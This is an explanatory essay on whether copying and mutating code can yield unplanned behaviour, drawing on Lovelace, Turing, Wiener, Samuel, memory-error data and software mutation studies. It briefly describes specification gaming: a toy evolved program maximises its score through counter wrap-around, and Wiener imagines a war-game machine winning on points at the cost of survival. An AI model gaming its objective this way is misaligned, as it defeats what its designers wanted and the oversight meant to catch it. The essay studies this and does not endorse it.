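# Can mutation and copying of code produce new behaviour, or only planned variation?

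## The objection, and how an evolutionary algorithm works

Digital evolution is evolution inside a computer. A program holds a population of pieces of code or data, copies some of them, changes the copies, and lets the more successful versions leave more copies than the rest. Some researchers use it to study evolution, because experiments are easier to run on a computer than on living organisms. Others use it as an engineering method, to evolve designs such as the gait of a walking robot. Both uses rest on the idea that evolution doesn't need a particular material such as DNA. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that evolution will occur wherever there is replication, variation and differential fitness (competition).

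A common objection grants that such programs run and denies that they can produce anything their designers did not plan. As an argument, it goes like this:

1. A computer copies code exactly, so every copy behaves just as its original did.
2. Random changes to working code only damage it.
3. Whatever survives still lies within what the programmer wrote, because the programmer set the rules for what can vary and how.
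4. Selection rewards only what the programmer asked for.
5. So every result is planned.

Each premise is about a different part of the algorithm. Premise 1 is about copying, and premise 2 is about mutation. Premise 3 is about the search space, which is the set of all genomes that the chosen representation allows. It also concerns whether many small selected changes can lead to anything the rules did not already contain. Premise 4 is about the fitness function, the score the program uses to choose what to copy.

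The premises support two separate arguments. The first is that copying is exact and random change is always harmful, so no useful variation ever arises. The second, based on the points about rules and selection, is that even if useful variants do arise, the programmer planned them. Showing that random changes sometimes improve a program answers only the first argument.

The argument matters for AI because developers copy models, alter them and keep the versions that do best. If the objection is sound, no system developed this way can acquire a behaviour that nobody planned, and the people who wrote the rules can tell us what it might do. If the objection fails, those people may answer honestly and still be wrong. Much of the current dispute over whether AI systems could evolve by themselves also depends on the premise about exact copying.

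### The loop

In this field, a genome is the code or data that the program copies and changes. Behaviour is what happens when a computer runs the genome or builds something from it. Different genomes can produce the same behaviour. A mutation is a change to a copy, made without regard to whether it will help.

Selection determines which genomes get copied. Lehman and colleagues distinguish two common methods. One resembles the work of a horse breeder who mates the fastest animals. The researcher writes a fitness function, an automatic measure of which results count as better. For a legged robot, it might measure how far the robot walks before falling, and the program then breeds from the controllers that went farthest. The other method resembles natural selection. Digital organisms compete for limited resources, such as processor time or storage space for their genomes, without a target or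 an explicit score. Premise 4 fits the breeder's method much better, since nobody specifies a result under the other one.

An evolutionary algorithm of the breeder's kind can be very short:

```
population = four random genomes
repeat:
    score every genome with the fitness function
    keep the two genomes with the highest scores
    copy each of those two
    flip one randomly chosen bit in each copy
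    population = the two kept genomes + the two changed copies
```

Copying in this loop is exact. The variation comes from a separate line, which the programmer put there for the purpose.

An example small enough to run by hand shows how the loop works. Suppose a designer wants programs that move a marker as far as possible along a row of eight squares, numbered 0 to 7. The marker starts on square 0. A genome has eight bits, which the computer reads as four two-bit instructions: 00 means stay, 01 means one square forward, 10 means two squares forward and 11 means one square back. The computer stores the marker's position in three bits, enough for the numbers 0 to 7. The fitness function returns the number of the square where the marker stops.

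The table follows four genomes through two generations. The draws are illustrative; a real random generator would give others.

| Stage | Genome | Moves | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 00100000 | 0, +2, 0, 0 | 2 | stays |
| Start | 01000000 | +1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | stays |
| Start | 00000000 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | drops out |
| Start | 01110000 | +1, −1, 0, 0 | 0 | drops out |
| Generation 1 | 00100100 (new) | 0, +2, +1, 0 | 3 | stays |
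| Generation 1 | 00100000 | 0, +2, 0, 0 | 2 | stays |
| Generation 1 | 01000000 | +1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | drops out |
| Generation 1 | 00000000 (new) | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | drops out |
| Generation 2 | 00110000 (new) | 0, −1, 0, 0 | 7 | |
| Generation 2 | 01100100 (new) | +1, +2, +1, 0 | 4 | |
| Generation 2 | 00100100 | 0, +2, +1, 0 | 3 | |
| Generation 2 | 00100000 | 0, +2, 0, 0 | 2 | |

In the first generation, one mutation flips the sixth bit of 00100000, which adds a step and raises the score from 2 to 3. The other flips the second bit of 01000000, which deletes that genome's only step, and the damaged copy drops out at the next selection. The second mutation fits what premise 2 implies about most mutations, and the first is an exception.

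In the second generation, one copy improves from 3 to 4 in the same way. The other mutation flips the fourth bit of 00100000, which changes "two squares forward" to "one square back". The marker is on square 0 when the program runs this instruction. Three bits cannot hold −1, so subtracting 1 from 000 gives 111, which is 7. The program gets the highest possible score by taking a single step in the wrong direction. It will survive the next selection, and no program that only moves forward can beat it.

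### Three meanings of "planned"

If "planned" means allowed by the rules, the designer planned the backward step. The instruction 11 was in the list, the code used a three-bit position, and the fitness function returned the number it was written to return. By that definition, every behaviour of every evolutionary algorithm is planned, short of a hardware fault. The rules do not allow, for instance, a jump of three squares in one instruction. No eight-bit genome encodes that jump, so mutation in this system cannot produce it.

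"Planned" can also mean foreseen. The designer pictured a straight row with a wall at each end and did not think of the counter wrapping round, so the backward step was unforeseen, although its cause was easy to see.

"Planned" can also mean that the designer wanted the result. In this sense, shuffling back one square is not planned behaviour, however the program scores, because the designer wanted long walks.

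Other combinations of these meanings are also possible. The genome 10101001 takes three double steps and a single one, ending on square 7. The rules allow this, and the designer foresaw something like it and wanted it. The genome 00000000 never moves, which any designer would foresee but not want. A behaviour can also be intended without being foreseen, as when someone writes a program to win at a board game and it wins by a tactic the programmer had never considered.

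The objection is persuasive largely because it switches between these senses. Premise 3 is true if "within what the programmer wrote" means allowed by the rules. Premise 4 is true of the score as written, but the walking example shows how far the score can be from what the programmer wanted. People mainly care about the conclusion in the other two senses. Someone who asks whether an AI system could acquire unplanned behaviour wants to know whether it might do something its makers neither expected nor wanted, and learning that the code permitted it would not reassure them.

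A defender of the objection can rightly answer that the designer could have foreseen the backward step here, because there are only 256 eight-bit genomes and a patient person could check them all. Of these, 24 score 7. Four of those walk there, and the other 20 end one step behind the start. The genome that walks farthest, 10101010, goes eight squares, comes back round to square 0 and scores nothing. But the number of genomes doubles with every added bit, and at 100 bits there are more than 10³⁰, too many for anyone to check.

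Lehman and colleagues consider the objection that an algorithm is a list of unambiguous instructions, so examining it should reveal all its possible outcomes. They reply that, by a well-known result in theoretical computer science, the outcomes of many programs cannot be predicted without running them. They suspect that people get the wrong impression from ordinary software, which engineers build to be predictable. They define surprise as an outcome that differs significantly from expectations, and they admit that this definition describes the experimenter's experience. They also warn of hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was once it has happened. The wrap-around in the walking example, for example, looks obvious after one has read about it.

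Surprise is therefore weak evidence on its own, since a careless designer is surprised more often than a careful one. It does show that the behaviour was unplanned, in the sense that this particular designer did not foresee it at the time.

### The objection from Lovelace to Samuel

Ada Lovelace raised the objection in 1843, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She warned against exaggerating its powers, writing that it could not originate anything and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. She still allowed for results that its users might not foresee. In the same notes, she looked forward to calculations too long or intricate for human brains, and mentioned setting the engine to work on arbitrary laws to obtain numbers that nobody would otherwise have thought of, though she did not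 rate this use highly.

Turing (1950) named her remark Lady Lovelace's objection, as philosophers still call it, and answered several versions of it. To the claim that a machine can never do anything really new, he replied that nobody can be sure their own original work did not grow from a seed planted by teaching. He thought a better version was that a machine can never take us by surprise, but he denied this from experience. Machines often surprised him, largely because he did not calculate enough to know what to expect, or calculated in a hurry. He expected critics to credit such surprises to a creative act on his part and not to the machine. He attributed the view that machines cannot surprise us to a fallacy to which philosophers and mathematicians are prone, the assumption that a mind which grasps a fact grasps all its consequences at the same moment. Anyone who concludes that a designer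 foresaw the results because the designer wrote the rules makes that assumption.

Later in the same paper, Turing described something close to an evolutionary algorithm. He estimated that about sixty programmers, working steadily for fifty years, might write a program able to pass for a human in conversation, and he wanted a quicker method. He proposed writing a simple program that simulated a child's mind, which he called a child machine, and then educating it. The first one would probably be poor, so the experimenter would try several and compare how well they learned. Turing likened this process to evolution, with the structure of the child machine corresponding to hereditary material, changes in it to mutation, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection.

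Turing hoped that this would be faster than natural evolution, in part because the experimenter need not rely on random mutations. An experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would fix it. Turing's use of "mutation" is broader than usual because it includes these deliberate repairs. He still thought it wise to include a random element. Learning, as he described it, is a search for behaviour that satisfies the teacher. There are probably very many satisfactory solutions, but a systematic search may have to test an enormous number of unsatisfactory ones before it reaches any of them.

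Two more of his remarks bear on the premises. He saw that a machine whose rules change by learning seems paradoxical, because its rules should completely describe how it will react, whatever its history. He answered that those rules do describe this and never change. Learning changes only more limited rules, which hold for a time, and he compared the arrangement to the Constitution of the United States. He therefore accepted premise 3 in the sense of "allowed by the rules". But he added that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", even if able to predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent. Given this, he found it strange to insist that a machine can only do what we know how to order it to do.

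The argument returned ten years later in the journal *Science*, in Norbert Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He entirely rejected the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that has not been put into it, and offered working checkers programs that learned as evidence.

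Wiener explained that a simple game program gives fixed numerical weights to factors such as pieces gained or mobility, and plays the move with the highest total. A learning program also stops from time to time to review past games, works out which weights would have best fitted the won games, and plays on with those weights. After 10 to 20 hours of this, the checkers program could clearly outplay the person who had programmed it, though it was still clumsy in the endgame. Wiener granted that the list of factors might be rigid, but he saw originality in the tactics, which could be quite unforeseen, and even in the detailed weighting of the strategy.

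In this case a single program learned, without a population of mutating copies, so the example does not test the premises about copying and random change. It is relevant to the step from rules to plans, because a person chose the factors and the goal of winning but did not foresee the details of how the program would play within those limits.

Wiener also granted that people may eventually understand the elements of any machine's behaviour, but he worried that they would understand them too late. A machine that works much faster than its operators may finish its task long before they understand how it did it, by which time their criticism is useless. He applied this to a learning machine that trains on war games to conduct a real war. If the rules for victory in the game do not match what a country wants, the machine may well find a policy that wins on points at the cost of everything else,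 including national survival. The backward step in the walking example is a harmless failure of the same kind.

Arthur Samuel, the IBM computer scientist who had written the checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces an extract in which he objects that a machine is not a genie, that it has no will, and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in", apart from the occasional malfunction. He argued that any intentions a machine seems to show are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones that follow from them by rules the programmer specified. To believe otherwise, he wrote, is to believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

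Samuel deserves a careful reading because he had lost to his own program and knew what it could do. His argument rests mostly on the clause about subsidiary intentions, which allows that a machine may arrive at aims nobody wrote down, provided they follow from what somebody did write down. That clause covers Wiener's unforeseen tactics. The two men disagreed little about what the program did. Samuel was asking where the behaviour came from, while Wiener was asking whether anyone could foresee it in time to stop it.

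Samuel held to his view. In comments sent to the mathematician P. R. Masani in March 1981, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later concern with the dangers of automation "almost paranoid" and complained that people who shared it were blaming the computer for "man's failings". That may be a fair way to assign blame. If the rules of a war game reward the wrong thing, the fault lies with whoever wrote them. But those people would not have planned, foreseen or wanted the result, even though the machine would have followed their instructions throughout.

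## Where variation comes from when software copies exactly

In online debates about whether AI could evolve, defenders of premise 1 say that computers already copy software perfectly an enormous number of times a day, and that cosmic rays will not flip enough bits to change this. They are nearly right about ordinary software. The hardware makes plenty of mistakes, but computers catch almost all of them before they affect a copy.

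### How a computer checks its copies

A checksum is a short number that a computer calculates from a longer piece of data. The sender transmits the number with the data, and the receiver repeats the calculation. If the results differ, something changed on the way, and the receiver can ask for the data again. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) studied 1,168 graphics processors of the kind that train AI models. The links between these processors check each packet of data and resend it after an error. About a third of the jobs that ran into a link error finished successfully. The rest failed, and a failed job doesn't pass on an altered program.

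Error-correcting memory can also repair the damage. For instance, the eight bits of 00100000, the genome from the walking example, can be arranged in two rows of four, with a check bit for each row and column. The check bit is 1 if its row or column holds an odd number of ones.

```
before           after one flip
0 0 1 0 | 1      0 0 1 0 | 1
0 0 0 0 | 0      0 1 0 0 | 0  <- mismatch
--------         --------
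0 0 1 0          0 0 1 0
                   ^ mismatch
```

After the mutation, one row and one column no longer match their check bits. The changed bit must be where they cross, so error-correcting memory would flip it back. The memory would do this even though the mutation raised the program's score from 2 to 3, because the checks depend only on the bits, not on what the program does.

Real memory uses a more efficient pattern of checks, typically eight extra bits for every 64. A common scheme, SEC-DED, repairs one wrong bit in each group and detects two. A stronger one, Chipkill, can repair the errors from an entire failed chip.

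### How many errors get through

Boixaderas, Bartolome and colleagues (2024), in *DRAM Errors and Cosmic Rays*, analysed 25 months of memory logs from MareNostrum 3, a supercomputer in Barcelona that used Chipkill error correction. The logs cover more than 2 trillion megabyte-hours (one megabyte-hour is a megabyte of memory in use for an hour). The machine corrected 4.5 million errors and failed to correct 71. The researchers found no sign that cosmic rays influenced the errors, though they want others to repeat the analysis at higher altitudes. A prototype in the same city, with mobile-phone memory and no error correction, logged 25 million errors in only 135 million megabyte-hours. The comparison is rough because the two machines had different chips and one faulty cell can produce many errors.

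For DDR4, a later generation of memory, a corrigendum to *A Systematic Study of DDR4 DRAM Faults in the Field* (Beigi, Cao and colleagues, 2024) gives rates of 72 faults per billion hours of operation for one manufacturer's chips and 96 for another's. About 77% of the faults affected a single bit. With SEC-DED, 17 and 23 faults per billion hours, respectively, would still cause errors that the memory could not correct. Chipkill reduces the figure for faults within a single chip to zero. Newer memory needs the stronger kind of protection because most errors in DDR5 chips can spread over as many as 16 neighbouring bits, according to *Cerberus* (2026). Grunzke (2026), writing for Microsoft, notes that even very rare faults can add up to an unacceptable number of errors in large data centres.

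Processor errors are a harder problem, because error-correcting memory preserves wrong results as reliably as right ones. In silent data corruption, a program finishes with no sign of an error, but its output differs from that of an error-free run. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, estimate that about 1,000 in every million chips at Google cause it. The figure ranges from 318 to 1,857 per million across eleven types of machine, and newer generations are not materially better. In tests, processors already known to be defective produced a median of about one wrong output per 1,200 hours of checking. Google takes suspect machines out of service, and *ITHICA* (2026) describes a pool of more than 3,000 such servers, from a fleet with many millions of processors.

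These numbers are larger than one would expect if software copied exactly, but a wrong output becomes a mutation only if the error lands in code or data that is later copied, gets past the checks, and leaves a program that still runs. Most wrong outputs don't meet these conditions. AI training is a partial exception. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) puts silent corruption in large training runs at one event every one to two weeks, and some of those errors could end up in the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. But training itself changes the weights repeatedly, so stray errors probably account for very little of the difference between one version and the next.

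### The chance of an exact copy

If copying changes each symbol of a genome with probability *u*, independently of the others, then a genome of *L* symbols is copied exactly with probability (1 − *u*)ᴸ, which is close to e⁻ᵘᴸ when *u* is small. The average number of changes per copy is *uL*.

The MareNostrum logs give a realistic rate of hardware errors. Dividing 71 uncorrected errors by 2,000 billion megabyte-hours gives about 3.6 × 10⁻¹¹ per megabyte-hour, or 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ per bit per hour if each error counts as one wrong bit. At that rate, if a 100-megabyte program sat in memory for an hour while the computer copied it, about one copy in 280 million would contain an error. This probably overstates the variation, because the memory detected all 71 errors, and a computer normally stops a program when it finds data it cannot repair. The logs don't include undetected errors, but those are presumably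 rarer.

Suppose a designer writes an evolutionary algorithm with 1,000-bit genomes that flips each bit of a copy with probability 0.001, more than 200 trillion times the hourly hardware rate. About 37% of the copies are unchanged, another 37% have one change, and the rest have two or more.

| Case | Bits (*L*) | Error rate (*u*) | Average changes | Chance of an exact copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
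| 100-megabyte program, one hour in memory | 8 × 10⁸ | 4.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 3.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.999999996 |
| Mutation rate of one in 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.37 |
| Mutation rate of one in 100 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.00004 |

How accurately hardware copies software depends heavily on error checking. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* cites a 2007 study at CERN, the European physics laboratory, which found 128 megabytes of permanently corrupted data among about 97 petabytes written, or roughly 1.2 bytes in a billion. If single bytes went bad independently at that rate, 11% of all 100-megabyte files would contain an error. Storage errors tend to come in clumps, so they would affect far fewer files, but the copying would still be imperfect. A checksum supplied with each file lets the recipient reject nearly all bad copies.

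### The error threshold

A designer who wants variation can also have too much of it. In 1971 the German chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how much copying error a population of self-copying molecules can tolerate, and his reasoning applies to programs too. Suppose the best genome in a population makes σ times as many copies as its average competitor. Only a fraction (1 − *u*)ᴸ of those copies are exact, so the best genome holds its place only if

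σ(1 − *u*)ᴸ > 1, or approximately *L* < ln σ / *u*.

Above this limit, called the error threshold, mutation destroys the best genome faster than selection can multiply it. If genomes are 1,000 bits long and the best one makes twice as many copies as the rest, the threshold is a mutation rate of about 0.0007 per bit. At 0.001 per bit, the best genome has to make more than 2.7 times as many copies as its competitors, and at 0.01 it has to make about 23,000 times as many.

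The formula leaves out the rare mutations that turn another genome back into the best one. It also treats every change as a loss, although a neutral mutation doesn't affect the tested behaviour. A designer can avoid the threshold by keeping the best genomes unchanged and mutating only their copies, as the loop in the walking example does.

Selection can preserve useful changes only if copying is fairly accurate. At hardware error rates, a genome could last almost indefinitely, but selection would have almost no new variants to act on.

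### Where the changes come from

The objection is right that accidents, such as memory faults, are a negligible source of variation in ordinary software. But programs can still vary, because copying errors are only one way to get a changed program.

In most evolutionary algorithms, as in the walking example, the changes come from a mutation operator, a separate procedure that alters the finished copy. It may flip a bit, replace an instruction or delete one. Many algorithms also combine pieces of two genomes. The programmer chooses the kinds of change and how often they happen, but a random number generator normally determines each change.

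A designer can instead make the copying itself unreliable, so that an instruction to copy a symbol occasionally writes the wrong one. Tierra, an early system of self-replicating programs, worked partly this way. The underlying computer still carries out the faulty copying exactly as the designer specified.

People are the main source of variation in ordinary software. A programmer copies a program, edits it and releases a new version, which other people may copy and edit. These edits have a purpose, so they are not mutations in the strict sense. An edit can still have effects its author did not foresee, and exact copying spreads them along with the intended ones.

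AI models also change through retraining, in which a developer takes a copy of a model's weights and trains it further on new data. Training may adjust billions of weights, and nobody chooses their individual values. The developer can then distribute exact copies of the result. Two retrained versions of the same model can therefore differ in many weights without any copying error.

Code can generate new code. Some computer viruses are designed to rewrite parts of themselves with each copy. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) sorts self-modifying AI systems by what they change: the prompt, a stored memory or library of skills, the weights, or the surrounding program that runs the model. Its examples include GENOME, which applies evolutionary operators to a small set of added weights, and the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites its own program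 code. In systems that rewrite their own code, a language model can write the changes.

Stored memory also undermines the second half of premise 1, that every copy behaves just as its original did. If two exact copies of an assistant each save notes from their own work, they soon hold different data. Anyone who copies one together with its notes passes the difference on.

Designers often build these sources of change into the system deliberately, but the results are planned only in the sense that the rules allow them.

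### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

For evolution, a change also has to be heritable. In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann designed, on paper, a machine that meets this requirement. He wanted to know how a machine could build another as complicated as itself, when the machines people make usually produce things simpler than themselves. His design, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, has three working parts and a tape:

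- a constructor, A, which can build any machine from a description of it;
- a copier, B, which duplicates a description without interpreting it;
- a controller, C, which runs the other two in the right order;
- a tape with a description of A, B and C.

To reproduce, the controller first has the copier make two copies of the description. It then has the constructor follow one copy to build a new A, B and C from loose parts. Last, it attaches the other copy to the new machine and releases the machine, which can now reproduce in the same way.

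Von Neumann's tape describes only the machine's working parts, not the tape itself. The machine uses the tape once as instructions for building the offspring's parts and once as plain data to copy, which gives the offspring its own tape. This avoids an infinite regress, because a tape that described the whole machine, including the tape, would have to contain a description of itself, which would contain another, and so on.

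This double use also makes changes heritable. If something alters the description, the constructor builds the altered part and the copier duplicates the altered text, so the offspring has the new feature and can pass it on. Damage to the working parts alone is not inherited, so a machine with a bent arm will build offspring with straight arms as long as it can still read its tape.

A quine, a program that prints its own source code, works on the same principle, as Zhang and colleagues point out. This one is in the programming language Python:

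```
c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)
```

The text between the quotation marks is the description, and the command after it does the work. The program prints its description twice, once in quotation marks as data and once as a working command. Suppose someone adds the harmless comment `# new` at the end of the program, outside the quotation marks. The program still runs, but its output is the original line without the comment. If the comment goes at the end of the quoted text instead, the output contains it in both places, and so does every later generation:

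```
c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c) # new'; print(c % c) # new
```

Von Neumann's scheme also allows a machine to have parts it does not need for reproduction. Zhang and colleagues call such an addition D and compare two kinds of random change to the tape. A change that damages the plan for A, B or C produces a machine that cannot reproduce, but a change to the plan for D can alter what the machine does without stopping it from reproducing, so its descendants inherit the difference.

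## What random changes do to working code

Premise 2 is that heritable changes always break the program, which would make them useless to evolution. Most people who have written software find the premise believable, because a single missing bracket can stop a long program from running.

### The case that mutation only breaks programs

In a 1966 talk, the mathematician Marcel-Paul Schützenberger compared a genome to a book, in which mutation changes letters or pages without regard to meaning (published in Moorhead and Kaplan, 1967, *Mathematical Challenges to the Neo Darwinian Interpretation of Evolution*). Selection acts on the living bodies that these books describe, and he saw no reason why books that differ by a few letters should describe similar bodies.

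His evidence came from computer programs. He put the chance of even seeing what a program would compute after random changes to single letters or whole blocks at less than 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, because "it just jams". He thought a mechanism that corrected the errors would not help much. The programs would then run, but he expected their results to bear almost no relation to the earlier ones, so selection would have nothing to build on.

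In the discussion, the geneticist Richard Lewontin replied that replacing one amino acid can shift the acidity at which an enzyme works best, which is a small and meaningful change. That is a good answer for enzymes, but it doesn't address programs. Schützenberger gave no data for his figure.

An earlier experiment seemed to support him. In 1958 Friedberg described a machine that tried many programs and, for each position in the program, chose the instruction that had most often accompanied success. He reported limited success, but *Some experiments in machine learning* (1959) noted that the machine made several hundred thousand errors before it first succeeded at one of the simplest tasks Friedberg could imagine. A task made of two such parts would take several hundred thousand times as long.

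That estimate assumes that the machine must get both parts right at once. If one attempt in 300,000 succeeds at each part, only one in 90 billion succeeds at both. A machine that could get one part right, keep it and then start on the other would need about 600,000 attempts. *A Learning Machine* (Friedberg, Dunham and North, 1959) reports that splitting a problem and taking the parts in order of difficulty helped. All-or-nothing scoring therefore slowed the search, as did the fragility of the code.

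Mind Matters' *Why Software Cannot Just Evolve* describes a more recent demonstration. Its author, Richard Stevens, is a fellow of the Discovery Institute, which promotes intelligent design. He wrote a BASIC program that prints the prime numbers from 2 to 101, and a simulation called InforMutation that randomly changes characters in it. He reports two mutations. One turned a 5 into a W, and the program stopped with a syntax error before printing anything. The other turned an N into a backslash, and the program printed 2 and then stopped. Stevens concludes that one small mutation is very often fatal, and that a program that survives one will probably fail after the next.

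Sceptics can also point out that by 2018, after more than sixty years of evolutionary computing, nobody had evolved from scratch, without human help, a program that would take an experienced programmer at least an hour to write. One system took 5,700 generations to produce a program that printed "hi", and more than six million to produce one that printed "I love all humans". A likely explanation is that working programs are scattered through an enormous search space, often with no path of small improvements between them.

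### Five mutations of one program

Stevens's program is short enough to mutate by hand. Here it is with shorter names and new line numbers:

```
1  FOR N = 2 TO 101
2  LIMIT = INT(N^.5 + 1)
3  D = 2
4  IF N = D THEN GOTO 8
5  IF N/D = INT(N/D) THEN GOTO 9
6  D = D + 1
7  IF D <= LIMIT THEN GOTO 5
8  PRINT N
9  NEXT N
```

The program takes each number N in turn and divides it by 2, 3, 4 and so on, up to a limit just above the square root of N. (INT drops the fraction from a number.) If a division leaves no remainder, the program skips to the next number. If every division leaves a remainder, it prints N. Each mutation in the table changes one character.

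| Line | Change | What happens | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | PRINT becomes PRIST | Syntax error at the first prime | Fatal |
| 6 | D + 1 becomes D * 1 | Prints 2, then repeats the same division forever | Fatal |
| 1 | 101 becomes 102 | Prints the same list, because 102 is not prime | Neutral |
| 2 | + 1 becomes + 2 | Prints every prime except 3 | Slightly different |
| 2 | + 1 becomes + 0 | Prints the same list with 246 divisibility tests instead of 270 | Useful |

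The program omits 3 because, with the higher limit, it divides 3 by itself, finds no remainder and rejects it. Every larger prime is above its own limit, so the program still prints it.

The last mutation eliminates about 9% of the tests because the original limit was one higher than necessary. It would be neutral if fitness depended only on the printed list, and an improvement if fitness also rewarded speed. But the extra 1 in the original protects against rounding errors. If a computer calculated the square root of 9 as 2.9999999, the new limit would be 2, and the program would print 9 as a prime.

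These five examples show that all four outcomes are possible, but a person chose them, so we can't use them to estimate how often each outcome occurs. None of them gives the program a new function, which is what Stevens was asking for.

### How often real programs survive

In *Software Mutational Robustness* (2012), Schulte, Fry and colleagues measured how often mutations were neutral in 22 programs totalling over 150,000 lines of code. They counted a mutant as neutral if it compiled and passed every test that the original passed. Each mutation copied a randomly chosen piece of code to another place, deleted one, or swapped two. For each program, they made at least 200 mutants of each kind, both in the C source code and in assembly code, the low-level instructions into which a compiler translates C. A piece was a whole statement in C and a single instruction in assembly code.

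On average, 36.8% of the mutants were neutral, and no program fell below 21.2%. The average for assembly code was 39.6%, which is very hard to reconcile with Schützenberger's figure of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed several such studies and put the share of harmless mutations in source code at about 30%.

A mutant can pass its tests because the tests are poor. Schulte and colleagues reduced this problem by mutating only code that the tests run, since a change anywhere else would pass automatically. They also compared programs that had good tests with programs that had bad ones.

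| Programs | Statements the tests run | Average share neutral | Lowest share neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four sorting algorithms | 100% | 26.7% | 21.2% |
| Four benchmarks with thousands of tests each | 82–96% | 29.8% | 21.2% |
| Fourteen off-the-shelf programs | 38% on average | 43.7% | 22.1% |

The off-the-shelf programs have the weakest tests and the highest share of neutral mutants, so some of those mutants are probably faulty in ways the tests miss. But more than a fifth of the mutants are neutral even in small programs with thorough tests.

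In another trial, on a bubble sort (a simple sorting program), the researchers required only that mutants compile and run without crashing, and 84.8% passed. About 27% passed with proper tests. Most mutants of this program therefore run to the end, but many give wrong answers.

The researchers also examined 35 neutral mutants of the bubble sort by hand, and all still sorted correctly. Twelve printed different spacing between the numbers, ten changed internal variables without consequence, and six did unnecessary work. At least 29 were not strictly equivalent to the original, because they ran differently or printed different output.

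Strict equivalence is much rarer than neutrality. In mutation testing, software engineers mutate programs to find gaps in their tests. Schulte and colleagues collected counts from four mutation-testing papers, which used different mutation operators, and found that 6% to 10% of mutants were equivalent to the original. So "neutral" always means neutral according to certain tests. In evolution those tests are the fitness function, and differences it does not measure can build up without affecting selection.

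### Why many changes never reach the output

A mutation can change what happens inside a program without changing the result. If a program finds the larger of 9 and 3, and a mutation turns the 3 into a 5, the answer is still 9. Most operations lose information in this way because they take in several values and return one, so an error may disappear at any step before the output.

Langdon (2022), in *Failed Disruption Propagation in Integer Genetic Programming*, tested how random errors affect evolved tree-structured programs, in which each operation passes its result to the one above. He inserted a random value into a running calculation more than 9.7 million times, and 99.7% of the test outputs stayed the same. In trees evolved to calculate Fibonacci numbers, the chance that an error reached the top fell exponentially with its depth *d*, and was between e^(−*d*/3) and e^(−*d*/5). For an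 error 15 levels down, that is between 0.7% and 5%.

These were errors in running programs and the trees were unusually deep, so the percentage does not carry over to ordinary software. Human-written code shows a milder version of the effect. In *Deep Mutations have Little Impact*, Langdon mutated an image-processing program written in C, and more than 53% of the mutants compiled and produced identical output. Almost none of the changes more than 30 nested functions deep affected the output, even when they altered the program's internal data. Hardware errors can also leave a program's behaviour unchanged. Shape of Code's *percolation of the impact of coding mistakes through a program* (2023) cites a study in which over 80% of bit flips had no detectable effect.

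This creates almost the reverse of Schützenberger's problem. Selection cannot favour a change that has no effect on the output. Langdon (2023) found that trees between 10 and 100 levels deep evolved best, and suggested that very large evolved programs should have an open structure that keeps most of their code within that distance of the environment.

A program can keep running after a change and still be damaged. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026) compared two ways of deliberately adding faults to OpenStack, a large system for running cloud computers. Small changes made by fixed rules more often left OpenStack running, which gave the error time to spread from one component to another. Broader changes written by a language model more often had effects that stayed in one place or disrupted the whole system.

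Tests can also miss a fault that does reach them. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) accepts that faults far from a test's check are harder to detect, but found that distance could not explain its results. It points instead to expected answers that change with the fault. For instance, a test that takes its expected answer from the code it is checking will pass however badly that code goes wrong.

### Representation

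The damage mutation does depends mainly on the representation, the way a genome encodes a program. Changing a random character in a line of Python often leaves a misspelt name, an unmatched bracket or the wrong indentation, and any of these can stop the program. InforMutation works on BASIC in the same way. Ordinary programming languages are hard to evolve character by character because their designers wanted mistakes to cause errors that a programmer would notice.

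Moving whole statements, as Schulte and colleagues did, avoids most syntax errors. A designer can avoid them entirely by using a language in which every possible genome runs. In the walking example, any eight bits make four valid instructions. Tierra's designer also built its instruction set to tolerate mutation.

Genetic programming, which evolves programs, often represents them as expression trees. The formula (x + 3) × (x − 1) is a tree with multiplication at the top and two branches below it. Every branch produces a number and every operation accepts numbers, so a mutation can replace any branch with any other and still leave a valid formula. Division by zero needs a special rule, such as returning 1.

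Stevens criticises Avida, a system in which small programs copy themselves and mutate, arguing that its programs can evolve only because people built it to avoid or tolerate errors. He is right that people built in the tolerance, and Schützenberger was right that evolution needs some match between changes to the text and changes to the behaviour. But a tolerant language ensures only that mutants run. The designer of the walking example made every genome valid without knowing that one of them would win by stepping backwards.

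In DNA, too, changing one letter of a three-letter word always leaves a readable word, because 61 of the 64 possible words stand for an amino acid and the other three mean "stop".

### Neutral networks

A neutral mutation leaves the score the same, but it changes which genomes the next mutation can produce.

The walking example shows how. Suppose its designer repairs the wrap-around by putting a wall at the start of the row, so that a marker on square 0 stays there if it tries to step back. The genome 00110000, which used to score 7, now scores 0. Flipping any one of its bits gives a score of 2 at most. A score of 3 is two flips away:

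| Genome | Moves | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 00110000 | 0, blocked, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 01110000 | +1, −1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 01100000 | +1, +2, 0, 0 | 3 |

The flip from 00110000 to 01110000 is neutral, because the marker steps forward and then back to where it began. A second flip then turns the backward step into a double step forward.

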